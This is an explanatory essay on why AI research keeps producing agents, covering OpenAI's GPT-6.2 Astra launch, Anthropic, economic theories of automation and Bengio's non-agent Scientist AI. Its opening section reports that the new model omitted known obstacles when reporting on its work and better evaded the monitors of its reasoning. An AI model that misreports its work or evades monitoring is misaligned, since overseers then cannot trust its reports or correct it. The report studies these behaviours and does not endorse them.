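OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. This was seven weeks after the report that it had shelved the previous version. OpenAI sold the new model for long professional assignments, such as building a valuation workbook, and charged developers 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. The pause caused no lasting drop in the use of agents inside OpenAI. Agent use by the median researcher was 62% higher in October than in September.

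OpenAI did change its safeguards, describing those on the new model as its strongest yet, and its researchers had been spending more time on safety, especially after July. But the model's behaviour hadn't clearly improved. According to its safety report, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it followed its developers' intentions. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI seems to have decided that it could contain such a model and didn't need to wait for a better behaved one.

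There is little evidence yet that rivals gained from OpenAI's pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and when Anthropic filed its prospectus a month later, thezvi thought the model was clearly the best available. But the third quarter ended only days after the pause began, so Anthropic's revenue for that quarter can't show whether customers switched. OpenAI still had other models to sell, and seven weeks is a short time for a large company to change suppliers.

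Anthropic's conduct is a second test. The company disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The same article lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training, one in July, one between August and September, and one between September and October.

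Those dates come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A laboratory that stopped using agents would therefore lose a product and fall behind in building the next one. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to improve AI, and it won't slow down unless they do too.

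## Can economic pressure and research culture be separated?

A laboratory that builds agents because it believes in them, sells them, and spends the revenue on better ones has both commercial and research motives. The two overlapped before there was an AI industry, because AI researchers took their idea of a rational agent partly from economics.

### An economist's idea of an agent

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what consistent choice between gambles requires. In the usual modern version there are four conditions:

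- You can rank any two options.
- If you rank A above B and B above C, you rank A above C.
- If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B.
- Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't reverse their order.

Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they had given every outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the option with the highest average utility.

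Suppose you prefer a train to a bus, and a bus to staying home. The train scores 1 and staying home scores 0. If a guaranteed bus ride is exactly as good to you as a 70% chance of the train and a 30% chance of staying home, the bus scores 0.7. A train with only a 60% chance of running scores 0.6, so the bus is the better choice. Russell and Norvig's rational agent does the same calculation with scores that a designer supplies.

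Herbert Simon, who built early reasoning programs with Allen Newell, came to AI from the study of organisations. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that nobody has the information or computing power to compare every option. Someone selling a house may set an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it. Simon and Newell's programs likewise searched selectively and stopped at a good enough solution. Simon later won the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in economics.

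Reinforcement learning has a similar history. The rule used to train DeepMind's Atari network derives from Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s on decisions made in stages. He did much of that work at RAND, which was then largely an Air Force research contractor.

Wellman wrote in *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (1995) that growing numbers of AI researchers were working within the economic paradigm, which treats problems as resource allocation and models behaviour as rational. *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) described the field's aim as building a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory.

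Utility theory works as well for giving advice as for building agents, so this shared mathematics doesn't show that anyone built agents to save on wages. In the 1960s Ronald Howard and others developed the theory into decision analysis, in which a consultant calculates the best option and an executive decides whether to take it. But the theory made agents easier to sell, because a company that already tracks hours watched or cost per order can give an agent that number to optimize.

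### Do researchers' beliefs decide what companies can buy?

Customers can only buy what somebody has built, so if researchers mostly try to replace people, sales of agents may partly reflect a shortage of good alternatives. Economists and technologists have made this argument in three well-known forms, though none of them uses quite the same distinction as the one between agents and tools.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019) contrasts automation, which takes tasks away from workers, with technology that creates new tasks for them. Acemoglu and Restrepo think companies automate too much because the US tax system favours equipment over labour, companies ignore the social value of jobs, and a few large technology firms, whose business depends on removing fallible humans, influence what everyone else works on. The last reason is partly about research culture.

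In the earlier example, where a person's time cost the buyer 60, the reliability threshold for an unchecked agent was 78%. If 15 of that 60 was tax, which the government can spend on something else, the cost to society was only 45 and the threshold for society was 84%. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would then be profitable for the buyer but wasteful overall.

Their main evidence is historical. In a related article, *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they estimated that automation reduced US demand for labour by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, the figures were 0.70% and 0.35%. But they inferred these effects from changes in labour's share of income within industries, and most of the period came before modern AI. A defender of the economic explanation could also accept nearly all of this, because a company that responds to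 a badly designed tax is still following its profits. Research culture is needed to explain only the influence of the large firms' outlook, which is the part of the argument with the least direct evidence.

Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl put much more weight on belief. In *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* (2020), they describe AI as the belief that systems designed by a small technical elite can and should become independent of people and eventually replace them. They think this belief spreads through the way people describe software. When a program tells cats from dogs, most people say that a machine has learned to see, whereas Lanier and Weyl would say that many people supplied examples that defined the difference. The first description hides the contributors, so it seems natural to fund machines instead of people. Their counterexample is Taiwan, a technically advanced society that used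 software to help citizens deliberate and reach agreement.

Taiwan shows that a society can choose differently, but not that ideology caused the choice elsewhere. Changing the vocabulary also wouldn't affect whether a coding agent fixes a bug while its user is away. The ideology, if it exists, has been around since at least the 1960s, so it can't explain why companies bought expert systems in one decade and agents in another. Although OpenAI's founders held something close to the belief Lanier and Weyl describe, the first product they sold was a text predictor.

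Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) attributes the focus on human-like AI to both research culture and economic pressure. Alan Turing's test made imitating people a famous goal, and researchers find it easier to make progress towards a clear target. Managers find it easier to replace one worker with one machine than to redesign a whole process, and policymakers encourage replacement by taxing labour more than capital. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because, as machines become better substitutes, bargaining power shifts from workers to the machines' owners, which makes it harder to change course.

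Brynjolfsson supports this with a thought experiment. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had free pottery, tunics and chariots, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the growth since then came from doing new things. This is a good argument that augmentation has been valuable, but it doesn't show how far Turing's goal diverted anyone from augmentation.

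The best reply is *Do we want less automation?* (2023), in which Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that automating one person's skill can augment many others. Navigation software automated a skill that London taxi drivers spend years acquiring, which let millions of ordinary drivers compete with them. If their argument is right, a researcher can't tell in advance whether a system will replace people or help them, and a different research culture might not have produced a very different labour market. However, their example is a tool that helps a person drive, and an agent that drives the car itself leaves that person much less to do.

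### Who pays researchers, and who chose the payers?

Money also affects what researchers believe is worth doing. According to *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research in 2021, while companies around the world spent more than $340 billion on AI.

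These figures show who had the money to set the direction of research, but not which direction they chose. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger and colleagues, found that companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities and concentrated on deep learning, which includes image classifiers as well as game-playing agents. To show that money shifted research towards agents in particular, someone would have to compare what researchers worked on before and after they moved to industry.

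The influence ran the other way in government, where researchers often controlled the money. Ivan Sutherland, who issued the work statement that preceded Shakey's contract, had recently finished a doctorate at MIT. Ron Brachman, who ran the relevant DARPA office when the CALO assistant began in 2003, had spent his career on how programs represent knowledge, and was president of AI's main professional association for part of that time. A request for an agent from men like these counts as sponsor demand, but it may have come from the same beliefs as the proposals they received.

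J. C. R. Licklider is an exception. His *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed using computers as tools, with people setting the goals and judging the results while computers did the routine work in between. He expected machines to do most thinking by themselves eventually, but thought the partnership might last 15 years first, or perhaps 10 or 500. Two years after the paper, he was running ARPA's computing office and funding laboratories whose leaders wanted machines that reasoned alone. A funder from the research community could therefore support agents because he trusted the researchers, without sharing the belief behind their work.

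### Supply and selection

The obvious way to combine the two explanations is to say that research culture produces designs for agents before anyone can use them, and economic selection then determines which designs survive and grow.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that laboratories produce 40 agent designs in a decade and 5% of them, or two, become reliable enough for some paying task. If patrons had funded twice as many designs, four would have succeeded, and few people would have noticed the difference. If better language models then raise the share to 50%, the same 40 designs produce 20 successes, and doubling the designs would add another 20. Past patronage should therefore have little commercial effect while agents are far from reliable enough for paying tasks, but a large effect once they are close.

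Neither economic pressure nor research culture alone explains why AI keeps turning into agents. Earlier research influenced which designs companies developed once agents became profitable, and the profit motive alone wouldn't predict that. The number of agents in use also jumped when reliability improved, which wouldn't have happened if it simply followed researchers' enthusiasm.

The combined account also predicts that successful agents will use inherited methods for tasks the methods' inventors didn't choose. For example, DeepSeek adapted OpenAI's *Dota 2* algorithm for language models.

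An account with two causes can absorb almost any history, since an agent without customers is supply and an agent with customers is selection. It needs to be possible to prove it wrong, and three findings would do that:

- Most commercially successful agents turn out to owe nothing important to people or methods from earlier, unprofitable work on agents.
- Large numbers of agents survive for a decade or more on investors' money without reaching the reliability threshold for any paying task.
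- Countries or companies with little history of agent research produce good agents as quickly and cheaply as those with a long one, once the same language models are available to both.

The most serious challenge to the role of research culture is that converting a strong predictor into an agent may take little effort, as Boaz Barak thinks. If so, agent designs were never scarce and research culture contributed little that mattered. But BabyAGI, which took very little effort, didn't work well, and reliable coding agents appeared after laboratories had trained models by reinforcement learning, which researchers had worked on for a long time without profit. DeepSeek's success is harder to interpret because the company had no agent programme of its own but could read what other laboratories had published.

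The account should also get harder to test, because it depends on a supply of designs that is independent of the market. Such a supply was easier to find when the Navy funded Soar than it is now, when most new AI PhDs join companies and agents earn those companies billions.

### Scientist AI, a deliberate attempt to avoid agents

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, is trying to build a highly capable AI system that isn't an agent. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, to develop the system, which he calls Scientist AI. In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he rejected the idea that people need agents to get the benefits of AI.

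*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scientist AI would work. If the training data includes a post claiming that a drug causes headaches, an ordinary language model learns to write similar posts. Scientist AI would record who made the claim and when, and treat whether the drug causes headaches as a separate unknown. A second component proposes possible explanations, and the predictor estimates how probable each one is. Training fits the predictor to a fixed set of data and never adjusts it according to what happened after someone used its answers. Reinforcement learning, which made coding agents reliable, adjusts a model according to the results of its outputs.

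When someone uses the system, a guardrail estimates whether releasing an answer would cause a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. The predictor itself could be dangerous only if it underestimated the harm in a coordinated way over many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the most training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The researchers argue that both numbers should be small but haven't measured them for a real system. They also don't yet have a complete algorithm for separating claims from facts, and the whole design depends on that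 step.

LawZero has so far produced mainly papers. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, found in July that it had about 40 staff and hadn't decided what its eventual product would be. Its support has come from patrons:

| Date | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US$30 million | Philanthropic donors |
| August 2025 | A grant of undisclosed size, which helped bring the total above US$35 million | Gates Foundation |
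| July 2026 | Computing resources | The chip maker NVIDIA |
| September 2026 | Up to C$300 million | Canada and Germany |

Bengio expected the first US$30 million to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). He planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for full-scale training, according to remarks quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Canada and Germany agreed to pay, but safety wasn't their only reason. In LawZero's announcement (2026), Canada's AI minister spoke of "sovereign AI capacity", its industry minister of good jobs, and Germany's digital minister of technological sovereignty. This is sponsor demand, and both governments might have backed a domestic agent company for some of the same reasons.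 The sum is also small for this industry. Anthropic had raised more than 450 times as much by June 2026.

LawZero is good evidence that a researcher's beliefs can determine what a laboratory builds, but weaker evidence about definitions of intelligence. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio explained that he changed direction because he became worried about the goals intelligence might serve, not because he had changed his mind about what it is. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports his view that most other laboratories keep backing agents because of pressure for immediate profits and lower costs. He is competing with those laboratories for money and talent, but he has also known many of their researchers for decades.

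Customers may eventually support LawZero too, though perhaps by buying a product that spreads agents. Its first planned product is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, including agents, to block harmful actions. A cheap and effective guardrail would lower an agent's reliability threshold, so buyers could sensibly use agents they would otherwise have rejected. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could build an agent around the predictor itself.

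If customers instead bought Scientist AI's predictions and had people act on them, in work where reliable agents were already available, LawZero would be strong evidence that economic selection can favour a tool. In July its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that he would celebrate even if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, a view that few investors would share but a patron might.
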